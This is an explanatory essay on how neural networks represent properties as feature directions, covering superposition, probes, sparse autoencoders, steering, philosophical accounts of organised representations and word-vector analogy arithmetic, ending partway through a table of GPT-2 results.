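# Families of similar feature directions in neural networks, and how models compute with them

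## Feature directions and how researchers study them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next, until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its internal states and the computations that link them. Much of this research starts from the idea that a network encodes a property of its input, such as a text being in French, as a feature direction, which is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity.

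### A layer's activity as a vector

While a network runs, each unit in a layer has an activation, which is a single number. The list of these numbers at a given moment is the layer's activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, the activation vector of a layer with 4,096 units specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Lengths and angles in that space follow the same formulas as in a room.

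The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Every token starts as a vector, its embedding, and each layer then adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components up to that point. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

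Attention moves information from one token to another. Several attention heads run in parallel, and each computes three shorter vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It rescales these dot products and turns them into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds them up, maps the sum back to full size and adds it to the current token's residual stream. In this way, the token "it" can pick up information from the token "bridge" earlier in a sentence.

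A feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number (commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each number in the longer list starts as the dot product of the token's vector and one row of the first matrix, so a unit responds more strongly the further the vector extends along that unit's row. Attention and feed-forward layers both begin with dot products and end with an addition. Because dot products depend on angles, the angle between two directions can affect what the network computes.

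### Two directions in three dimensions

Take a layer with only three units. Suppose that it encodes "this text is in French" along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "this text is about cooking" along v = (0, 0, 1). Both have length 1. For a French recipe the activation vector might contain two parts of the first and three of the second:

h = 2u + 3v = (1.2, 1.6, 3)

We can read the French part back by projecting h onto u. Since u has length 1, the projection is just the dot product, 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. This equals the value we put in because u and v are at right angles.

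Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For u and v it is 0. If we tilt the cooking direction to w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, its cosine similarity with u is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. The same recipe now gives 2u + 3w = (1.2, 3.4, 2.4), and projecting this onto u gives 3.44 instead of 2. The extra 1.44 is 3 × 0.48, the amount the cooking part adds to the reading for French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this interference in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

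The meaning of the number 2 depends on the property. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that for a property like loudness or redness, a larger projection may track how much of the property there is. A text can't be more or less about the Matterhorn in the same sense, so the projection is better read as how relevant the input makes the mountain to the prediction.

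### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that networks encode properties like this is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace the observation to work from 2013 on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Elhage and colleagues break the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that an activation vector decomposes into pieces that can be understood independently. The second is that each piece has its own direction, so the vector is a weighted sum like the one for the French recipe. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the network is a linear function of the text. The network may take many nonlinear steps to work out that a text is in French, and only the way it represents the answer in the activation vector is linear.

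The way networks are built gives a reason to expect properties to be stored as directions. A unit in the next layer starts by computing a dot product, so it can detect a property in one step if that property lies along a direction. A property stored in a more complicated form would take further layers to extract.

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of the features that networks use are directions, and the strong form holds that all or nearly all of them are. There is good evidence for the weak form. Researchers have found directions for many properties, and adding some of those directions to a running model changes its output in the expected way. But these findings don't show that networks use nothing else. Smith's alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that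 a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit item. For example, a chess program might move its knights correctly because of how a collection of circuits and rules of thumb behaves together, with no state that represents the rule about knights. A complete catalogue of directions would then leave out that rule.

Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong form is wrong. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, such as variables whose values lie along a curve, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Asking how feature directions relate to one another requires only the weak form.

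### More directions than dimensions

A room has only three directions at right angles to each other, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096. A language model presumably has to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which allows many more directions than dimensions but causes some interference between them.

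Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. One network compressed five input variables of differing importance into two dimensions, then reconstructed them using a ReLU. When the variables were usually active, the network kept only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. Two variables can share a line this way because when one is active, the reading for the other goes negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. They interfere only when both are active at once. When each variable was zero 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

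Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.31. Nothing in the synthetic data made neighbouring variables resemble each other. Their directions are this close because five directions had to fit in a plane. Since a small angle may result from crowding alone, someone who found this pentagon in a real network and knew only the angles could easily mistake it for a family of five related properties.

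If feature directions in a large model were random, the typical cosine similarity between two of them would be about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A similarity of 0.31 would be about 20 times as large. Training doesn't place directions at random, so this is only a rough baseline for how much crowding to expect, but an angle smaller than chance would predict still needs an explanation.

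A layer can fit a very large number of feature directions. Garg and colleagues separate two requirements that are often combined in the linear representation hypothesis: that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover each weight. Suppose a layer has to handle m features, of which at most k are active at a time. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for the first requirement. For linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and that it can't be much smaller. When k features are active, each can add a small error to the same readout, so each error has to be smaller than about 1/k. The number of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, which gives the k². Because the number of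 dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, adding dimensions raises the number of possible features exponentially, as long as few are active at once. That condition is plausible for text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower, in Beckmann and Queloz's example, rarely calls for quantum physics as well.

All this shows that small networks use superposition. It is less certain that large language models do so to the same degree. The usual evidence is that single units often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which units behaved like this even though the network had enough units to represent each thing separately.

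### Reading directions out and writing them in

Researchers find feature directions in two main ways. If they know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from activation vectors. For example, they might run the network on French and English texts, save the activations and train a classifier to tell the two languages apart. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

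A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second, smaller network with a wide middle layer, and it learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z lists how much of each to use. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard it pushes. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guess what it encodes. In 2024 a team at Anthropic, led by Templeton, extracted millions of such entries from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present.

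Neither method shows that the network uses the information the researcher reads out. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as French accents instead of French. And a complicated probe can compute the property from other information in the activations, even if the network does not.

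To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector. A common way to compute a direction for refusal is to subtract the average activation over prompts the model answers from the average over prompts it refuses. Adding or removing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. Templeton's team steered with the Golden Gate Bridge entry. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the team held this entry at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

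Researchers can also remove a direction. In the three-dimensional example, subtracting 2u from h leaves (0, 0, 3), which still represents a recipe but has no French component. If the model then gets worse at predicting French words, the direction mattered. If it doesn't, the direction may still have mattered, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can save the activations at some layer while the model processes "The Louvre is in the city of", then copy part of them into the same layer while it processes "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied part carried information about the city that later layers use. A researcher can copy a layer's entire activation vector or just its component along one direction, which makes patching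 a good follow-up to a probe. Steering is less precise. It is evidence that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't explain how the network normally produces that output. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can produce the expected behaviour by a route the network wouldn't normally take.

### What does "feature" refer to?

The word "feature" is ambiguous, and this matters for everything said so far. Williams's *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) collects passages from leading papers that use the word for something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction, and others that use it for something in the input, such as a dog's snout. Sometimes the same paper uses it both ways. The ambiguity remains, since Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to, while Barez and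 colleagues, four years later, treat it as a geometric structure in activation space.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the study of minds and brains. The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. If a feature direction represents "in French", the direction is the vehicle and "in French" is the content. Williams and colleagues note that this distinction also separates two research questions. One is what a model represents, for instance whether it represents causes in the world or only patterns among words. The other is which states inside the model do the representing.

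The distinction also raises the question of how relations between vehicles correspond to relations between contents. Vehicles have angles between them, while contents have relations such as Tuesday being next to Wednesday or a greyhound being a kind of dog. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't require the two to match. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call a weighted sum of directions a "bag of features", which has no internal arrangement. They doubt that this can fully describe how networks represent information, since most computer programs rely on far richer data structures.

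Smith illustrates this worry with coloured shapes. A model could encode three colours and three shapes with six directions, and represent each coloured shape as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could report nine entries, one for each coloured shape. Every entry would have a correct description, but the list wouldn't show that "red circle" and "red square" share the direction for red. The importance of this omission depends on whether the network's feature directions work as separate labels or form families, in which similar directions stand for similar things.

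## Organised families, lists of labels, and maps

Philosophers have already worked out a version of this question for animal signals and brains. Nicholas Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, distinguishes sets of vehicles (the signals or physical states that carry content) that work as labels, sets in which similar vehicles stand for similar things, and representations that work like maps. He builds on Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2017 paper, which introduced the idea of "organization" as part of a theory of signs.

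### Lanterns, dances and maps

Paul Revere and his helpers agreed on a signal from a Boston church tower: one lantern if the British army came by land, two if it came by sea. The signal would have worked just as well the other way round, because the lanterns' number didn't reflect any ordering of land and sea. Shea calls this a nominal system, meaning that all that matters about a signal is which one it is. Vervet monkeys have another such system, with different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, to which other vervets respond by looking up, looking down or climbing. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, a review of an earlier book by Shea, notes that a system like this could have one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism.

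Suppose Revere's helpers had instead used the brightness of a lantern to signal the size of the army. A slightly brighter lantern would mean a slightly larger army, and this one rule would cover every brightness, including ones nobody had used before. The brightnesses form an organised family. Other examples are the honeybee's waggle dance, in which more waggles mean that the nectar is further away, and a neuron whose firing rate rises with the number of objects an animal sees. The members of such a family exclude one another, because a lantern has only one brightness at a time and a neuron only one firing rate.

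Shea requires one systematic function to fix the contents of the whole family, so it isn't enough for similar vehicles to happen to have similar contents. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, show why with two imaginary thermometers, each with 100 heights of mercury and 100 temperatures. In the first, a taller column stands for a higher temperature. For the second, someone assigns temperatures to heights one by one at random and by luck ends up with the same pairs. The second is a list of 100 labels, but nobody could tell it from the first by the pairs alone. A table of a network's feature directions and their meanings is also a list of pairs, so it can't show whether one systematic function fixes those meanings.

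The distance between two dots on a map stands for the distance between two towns, which neither dot could represent by itself. In a structural representation, as Shea defines it, a relation between vehicles (here, the dots) represents a relation between the things they represent. His main example from the brain is the rat's place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Chains of these cells also fire in sequence when the rat isn't moving, and the chains correspond to possible routes. On Shea's reading, one cell activating another represents that the second place is near the first, so the rat could find the shortest route by picking the shortest chain. The neuroscientist John Krakauer questioned the evidence that rats navigate this way, and Shea agreed that it isn't conclusive in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a 2021 reply to reviewers of his book.

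Some writers have described the bee dance as a kind of map too, but as far as anyone has reported, bees never compare two dances. A bee that follows a four-waggle dance flies about 400 metres, whether or not another bee has just danced six. The difference of two waggles affects nothing they do, so it has no content of its own. The dance's angle gives the direction of the nectar, but as Camp notes in a review, the angle and the number of waggles work independently.

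Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, draw a finer distinction, between organised and encoded systems. A system of alarm calls is organised if louder calls roughly go with closer threats and hearers respond to the loudness. It is encoded if the loudness follows an exact rule, such as 110 decibels minus one for each metre of distance. They class the bee dance as encoded. Shea's definition requires a systematic function, so it includes encoded systems.

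They also describe an alarm system in which frightened animals call more loudly but hearers respond only to whether there is a call. An observer could measure how loudness varies with distance, but the system is still nominal because the hearers don't use the loudness. Measuring similarities between vehicles is therefore never enough to establish an organised family, because we also have to know how the rest of the system uses them.

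### A neuron that adds

Shea lists some well-known advantages of organised families. They take few resources to implement, because one mechanism can handle every quantity. They extend to new cases. Even if no bee had ever found nectar at exactly 400 metres, a four-waggle dance would still send the others to the right place. They also tolerate noise, since a slightly wrong firing rate stands for a slightly wrong number, which is often good enough.

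To these he adds an advantage that he thinks others have overlooked, which is that organised families can work together to compute. His example is a circuit in which a third neuron fires at the sum of the rates of two others. Suppose that each neuron fires five times a second for every object it represents. Neuron 1 represents three objects by firing at 15, neuron 2 represents four by firing at 20, and neuron 3 fires at 35, which stands for seven. This works for any two numbers a and b, because

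5a + 5b = 5(a + b)

The circuit has no stored list of sums. It gives 30 + 45 = 75, which stands for 15, even if it has never added six and nine before. If noise pushes neuron 1 from 15 to 16, the total stands for 7.2 instead of 7.

Shea calls the pattern of causal transitions between vehicles a processing structure. In the adder, this pattern matches a pattern among the contents, since the rates add up in the same way as the numbers they represent. He contrasts the adder with an imaginary animal that has separate detectors for 3, 7 and 11, perhaps because flowers with those numbers of petals call for different behaviour. These detectors are labels. Nothing about the detectors for 3 and 7 leads to 10, and no two of the animal's numbers add up to a number it can represent. If it had a detector for every number up to 100, it would still need a table with 5,050 entries to add any two of them.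 Real animals may have systems like this. The mantis shrimp seems to have a separate detector for each of about a dozen colours, with no common scale of similarity.

The adder can give wrong answers if the code is scrambled. Suppose that a firing rate of 15 now stands for four, 20 for seven and 35 for three. An animal could still recognise numbers as well as before, because each rate still stands for one number. But when the adder receives four and seven, it adds 15 and 20 and fires at 35, which now stands for three instead of eleven.

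Having similar rates stand for similar numbers isn't enough for addition either. Suppose a neuron's rate is ten times the base-2 logarithm of the number, so that 4 gives 20 and 8 gives 30. The third neuron fires at their sum, 50, which stands for 32, so the circuit has multiplied. Shea notes that real neurons are unlikely to follow a straight line and treats this as a harmless simplification. That is fair for his general point, but a researcher who wants to know which computation a circuit performs has to know the exact shape of the code, not just that it is organised. The same holds for language models, which use a different code for numbers.

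Even so, the adder isn't a map on this account. Neuron 3 computes one rate from two others, but the relation between those two doesn't represent anything.

### Can any mechanism compute anything?

If the same three neurons can add or multiply depending on the code, other codes might make them compute other things. For example, if 15 stands for France, 20 for a request for the capital, and 35 for Paris, the adder answers a geography question by computing 15 + 20 = 35. With enough freedom to choose what a mechanism's states stand for, almost any mechanism computes almost anything. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about physical computation in general, that a wall or a bucket of water might count as running any program. If this objection is right, the claim that organised families are useful for computing is empty.

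Shea replies with three constraints. First, the processing structure has to be a real feature of how the system works, so that similar values of some physical property have similar causes and effects. For the adder, that property is firing rate. Second, the contents have to come from relations to the world that the system could exploit, such as correlations. If neuron 1 fires faster when there are more objects in view, the number of objects is a candidate for its content, but France isn't. Third, the transitions must be able to carry out the function in question on the candidate contents that these relations supply for the inputs and the output. If neurons 1 and 2 correlate with the sizes of two groups, neuron 3 is suited to computing the total.

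This rules out the geographic interpretation. It also settles whether the circuit adds or multiplies, since a researcher can measure whether the rates rise in proportion to the number or to its logarithm. We can't separately choose what neuron 3 represents, because its correlation with the total comes from summing the other two.

More than one interpretation can still fit the same circuit. More objects usually cover more area, so the rates may correlate with surface area as well as number, and the circuit is then also suited to adding areas. Shea accepts this and expects the task to narrow the choice further. He also distinguishes a processing structure that a system could use for some computation from one that it does use, and he leaves the question of actual use to a full theory of content. The reply therefore answers the charge of emptiness but doesn't establish what a particular circuit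 represents. Finding that out takes experiments that separate variables that normally vary together, for example by showing an animal a few large objects and then many small ones. Philosophers also disagree about when a correspondence with the world is enough to determine content at all.

He adds that neuroscientists routinely classify circuits by the computations they are suited to, and the objection doesn't seem to hinder them. I give this less weight, because scientists can do good work with a loosely defined notion.

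### Symbols inside neural networks

Shea uses artificial networks to show where organisation stops. He borrows a definition of a symbol from a 2015 review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. On this definition, all that matters about a symbol is whether it is the same as another symbol or different. Names work this way. The name "Pam" looks more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but people don't infer from this that Pam and Sam are themselves alike.

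He thinks the activation vectors in neural networks are mostly organised, because similar vectors usually lead to similar processing. Layers make this likely because they begin with dot products, which change only slightly when the inputs change slightly.

The nonlinear steps can remove such differences, however. After a ReLU, inputs of −0.1 and −5 have the same effect on later layers. Shea suggests this could happen on a larger scale in a network that sorts greyscale pictures of clothing. In a plot of its third hidden layer, the pictures fall into clusters. If later layers respond identically to every point in a cluster, and in unrelated ways to different clusters, then the clusters are symbols. Shea doesn't test whether the network works this way, and the plot isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show what later layers do with the differences within a cluster.

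A single vector can also be partly a symbol and partly a measure of degree. Its cluster might label an object's category, while its position within the cluster represents the object's size. Or each cluster might stand for a different individual, with the cluster's position along one direction representing how socially dominant that individual is.

### Where other philosophers draw the lines

Camp's review challenges the boundary between organised families and maps by describing three ways a rat could find a route with the same place cells. The first keeps a list of pairs of neighbouring places, joins the pairs into routes, and labels each route with a number for its length. The second replays the firing sequences from earlier trips, joins those that share an endpoint, and compares how long the replays take. The third lets activity spread outwards from the starting cell until it reaches the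 goal, then switches off the cells that aren't on a connecting path.

All of these designs could find a route, but they would go wrong in different ways. In his reply, Shea doesn't count the list as a structural representation, because each entry works like a sentence. He does count the replay design, which uses one cell's activation of another to track how close two places are, and the spreading design, which he agrees is the only one that resembles a whole map. He also concedes that the list design is consistent with much of the replay data he had cited, so even recordings of cells firing in the right order can leave open which kind of representation an animal has.

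A neuron that subtracts is a harder case for Shea's account. Suppose it receives rates of 35 and 20 and fires at 15. It responds to the difference between two vehicles, and that difference stands for a difference in number, so this looks like a relation that represents a relation. Camp stresses in a review that an animal can use representations of quantity to compare quantities with each other, and Shea himself uses choosing the larger of two collections as an example of tolerance to noise. He could answer that the subtracting neuron turns two rates into a third, just as the adder does, and that its output carries the content. But Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a similar mechanism as an example of structural representation. Some insects store a snapshot of the view from a food source and later move so as to reduce the difference between the snapshot and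 what they see. For Artiga, that difference represents the distance to the food. Whether comparing two vehicles counts as using a relation between them seems to depend on how we describe the computation.

Artiga sets out five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the last. All of them require a structural correspondence: a mapping f from vehicles to things in the world such that a relation V holds between two vehicles exactly when a relation H holds between the things they map to,

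V(v₁, v₂) ↔ H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

The loosest definition adds only that this correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds. Very simple detectors meet it, such as a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on in response to a bat's ultrasound. The next definition requires the system to use the relations as well as the individual vehicles. The stricter definitions require, in turn, a component that is sensitive to the relation, a variety of mathematical operations on the vehicles, and use of the vehicles when the thing they represent is absent.

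To test whether a system uses the relations, Artiga proposes weakening the match between V and H, while each vehicle still stands for its own item, and seeing whether performance suffers. He thinks it would not suffer for a light-sensitive cell that fires faster in brighter light. We could rearrange the cell's firing rates in any way, and the animal would behave as before as long as each rate still had the right effect. A list of rates, light levels and effects would describe the cell completely.

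The adder gives a different result, since scrambling its code ruined the addition. It therefore passes a test meant for structural representation, even though Shea classes it as merely organised, partly because the two philosophers draw different boundaries. The test checks whether performance depends on how the vehicles are arranged, while Shea's definition of a structural representation also requires that a relation between vehicles itself carries content.

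Artiga doubts that structural representation is a distinctive kind of representation. He thinks the properties that stricter definitions add may provide most of the explanation, and that these properties may not naturally go together. He also notes that several philosophers have claimed that neural networks mirror the structure of what they represent, but that someone still has to show that weakening the match makes the networks perform worse. These doubts are a good reason to investigate the properties separately before deciding what to call the result.

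Unlike Shea, Lee and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Their mirroring score is the share of a system that remains after removing the fewest items needed to make the relations match perfectly. For example, a map key might use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities, with darker shades for denser populations, except that the two darkest are swapped. Removing one of the swapped shades and its density repairs the key, so it scores 0.99. A second measure, purity, is how much of a system is organised rather than made up of labels. If ten letters stand for ten cities and three letter sizes stand for three ranges of population, the sizes are organised but the letters are labels, so the purity is 3/(3 + 10), or about 0.23.

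Applying these measures requires the rule for interpreting a system, which is easy to find if someone has written it down. Researchers have to work out a trained network's rule from how the network processes its vehicles, so the scores can't replace an account of that processing. But they make it easier to describe a family with a few members out of place.

Researchers also disagree about whether maps are a separate kind of representation. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that they are the same kind as a liquid thermometer, but with more dimensions. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, objects that adding dimensions to a system doesn't add any operation that uses the relations within it. A computer could store positions in a hundred dimensions and still only look them up one at a time.

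### Applying the distinction to feature directions

Shea writes about patterns of activation in networks but doesn't discuss feature directions, so applying his account to them extends it. Mallory has made a similar extension to language models, arguing that they contain several kinds of representation. On his view, some ways of dividing text into tokens provide plain labels, and feature directions carry contents of their own.

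Feature directions can be similar in three ways. The simplest is similarity in strength along one direction, as with loudness. This closely resembles the firing-rate example, because an activation vector has only one projection onto a given direction at a time.

Features can also be similar in their position on a curve. For example, a network might represent people's ages along a curve in activation space, with neighbouring ages at neighbouring points. Such a curve, or a surface that represents more than one variable in this way, is called a manifold. One rule can still describe the whole family, but because the curve bends, a researcher who looks along a single direction may see only part of the order.

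The remaining form is the angle between directions that each have their own content. The direction for "greyhound" might lie 40 degrees from the direction for "poodle" and nearly at right angles to the direction for "teapot". This fits Shea's account less well, because these directions don't exclude one another. A text can mention both a greyhound and a poodle, and its activation vector can then contain both directions.

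The angle between two feature directions almost automatically affects how the next layer responds to them. In the three-dimensional example of the French recipe, the direction u for French and the tilted direction w for cooking had a cosine similarity of 0.48. A unit in the next layer whose weights lie along u responds with 1 to a vector equal to u and 0.48 to one equal to w. But if the unit subtracts 0.5 before applying a ReLU, its responses are 0.5 and 0. For this unit, the two directions are then separate labels despite their similarity, though other units in the same layer might respond to both.

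Similarity between feature directions can affect a network's processing, but the network uses that similarity only if it helps produce the right answer. If a unit has learned something about greyhounds that also holds for poodles, a partial response to "poodle" helps the network generalise. If two unrelated directions are close only because the layer is crowded, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, a partial response is an error.

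This gives three questions to ask about any proposed family of feature directions. One is whether similarity is graded, meaning that closer vehicles have more similar contents, to a greater extent than crowding would produce. Measurements of activation vectors can answer this.

Another question is whether processing uses the arrangement, which takes an intervention to test. A researcher could move an activation vector part of the way from one member of the family towards another. In an organised family, we'd expect the output to shift towards contents between the two, while with labels it should stay the same and then jump, or stop making sense. A smooth shift is evidence of use but, as with steering, it isn't proof. It would be stronger evidence if the model did worse at its task when a researcher disturbed the arrangement but kept each member recognisable, as in Artiga's test.

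The last question is whether a relation between two members itself represents something, as the distance between dots does on a map. For this, the two members have to be present together, some component has to respond to the relation between them, and that relation has to stand for a relation between their contents. Attention is an obvious place to look, because its dot products compare different tokens. Mallory argues that this lets transformers exploit relations that a recurrent network, which compresses the preceding text into a single vector, has no operation for computing. But a large dot product shows only that a query matched a key. To represent that one city is near another, for example, the dot product would have to vary with the distance between them, and the model would have to rely on that variation to answer correctly.

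## Relations between words as added vectors

Word embeddings provided early evidence that the arrangement of vectors can carry meaning. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a small network that learns one vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. They reported that if you take the vector for "king", subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". Similar sums linked countries to their capitals and singular nouns to their plurals. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace the idea to earlier work by cognitive scientists who modelled analogies as parallelograms.

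### A parallelogram of words

Suppose that each word's vector has only two numbers, with "man" at (5, 1), "woman" at (5, 3) and "king" at (2, 6). The offset from "man" to "woman" is the difference between their vectors:

(5, 3) − (5, 1) = (0, 2)

Adding this offset to "king" gives (2, 8). If "queen" is at (2, 8), the four words are the corners of a parallelogram, because the step from "king" to "queen" has the same length and direction as the step from "man" to "woman". Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the sum almost never lands exactly on a word. In the standard test, the answer is therefore the word with the highest cosine similarity to the sum, excluding the three words in the question.

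The rule greatly affects the results. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors on Mikolov's own set of analogies, which covers 14 relations. Without the rule, the word nearest to the sum was the starting word in 93% of cases, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would usually give "king". According to *Sentence Analogies* (2020), Nissim and colleagues also drew attention to this rule, which drastically raises scores. Linzen acknowledges that a person wouldn't answer "king" either, but a scoring rule isn't evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

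With the rule in place, the test can give the right answer even when there is no parallelogram. If "queen" is at (3, 6) instead, the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0), at right angles to the step from "man" to "woman". The sum is still (2, 8). Its cosine similarity is 0.997 to "king", 0.976 to "queen", 0.71 to "woman" and 0.43 to "man". Once the rule removes "king", the answer is "queen", simply because "queen" is close to "king". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it also gives "queen", because the result, (2, 4), points in the same direction as (3, 6).

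Linzen checked how often this happens with real vectors. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, without adding the offset, was right 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Over all the relations, adding the offset scored 60% in one set of vectors, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour method. The offsets therefore helped, but much less than the 60% score suggests.

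He also reversed each analogy, which lowered accuracy from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals and their countries. Reversing an analogy only flips the sign of the offset, so accuracy shouldn't have changed if the test measured only whether offsets are consistent.

The relation between cities and states has a further problem. If adding one vector o takes both Chicago and Springfield exactly to Illinois, then

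Chicago + o = Springfield + o

and the two cities must have the same vector. A constant offset can be exact for a relation that pairs each item with a different partner, but when many items share a partner it can only be approximate.

### What survives the criticism

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the faults of the test from the question of whether the regularities exist. Write b for "king", b* for "queen", o for the offset from "man" to "woman", and p for the offset from "king" to "queen". Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score for "queen" is

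(b + o) · b* = b · b* + o · p + o · b

Only the middle term depends on whether the two offsets agree. The first term measures how similar "king" is to "queen", and the last doesn't involve "queen". In the example with "queen" at (3, 6), the three terms are 42, 0 and 12, so none of the score comes from agreement between the offsets. Fournier and colleagues calculated the terms for 40 relations in a widely used set of word2vec vectors. The first term was the largest on average. The middle term was usually smaller but always positive.

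A positive middle term can still be misleading, because parallel offsets may show only that countries and capitals form two separate groups. Suppose all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, with France at (1, 1), China at (1, 2), Paris at (11, 1) and Beijing at (11, 2). If we pair them wrongly, the offset from France to Beijing is (10, 1) and the offset from China to Paris is (10, −1). These offsets have a cosine similarity of 0.98, though neither connects a country to its own capital.

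To deal with this, Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs from the same relation. They found that grouping may explain part of the success of word vectors, but in several popular sets of vectors, the offsets of true pairs were more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. So word embeddings encode some relations as roughly consistent offsets, although the usual test exaggerates how well they do so.

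The fact that the vectors are arranged this way doesn't show that any network uses the arrangement. Word2vec has no component that subtracts "man" from "king"; the researchers do that afterwards. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that word2vec is just a lookup table. If the word "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place, so the arrangement doesn't extend to new cases as the bee dance does.

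### Capital cities in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this kind of addition inside a language model. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a transformer with 24 layers, numbered from 0 to 23. Their prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. To see how the prediction changed from layer to layer, they took the residual stream after each layer and applied the step that normally turns the final layer's vector into a prediction.

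After layer 18 the top prediction was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw". The feed-forward part of layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the residual stream. If that vector means something like "capital of", adding it should also change the prediction from other countries to their capitals.

To test this, they saved the vector and ran the model on nonsense, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times and cut off just before the next "China". Nothing in this text suggests capitals, and the model would normally predict "China". They then replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers from about layer 18 to the end with the saved vector, and the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

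They did the same for two other tasks, capitalising a word ("brown" to "Brown") and putting a verb into the past tense. Each vector came from a single ordinary prompt. They also tried each vector on a second set of words, using US states for the first task, words other than colours for capitalising, and irregular verbs for the past tense.

| Task | Correct word became the top prediction | Little or no effect, main set | Little or no effect, second set |
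|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% | about 20% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | about 4% | about 5% |
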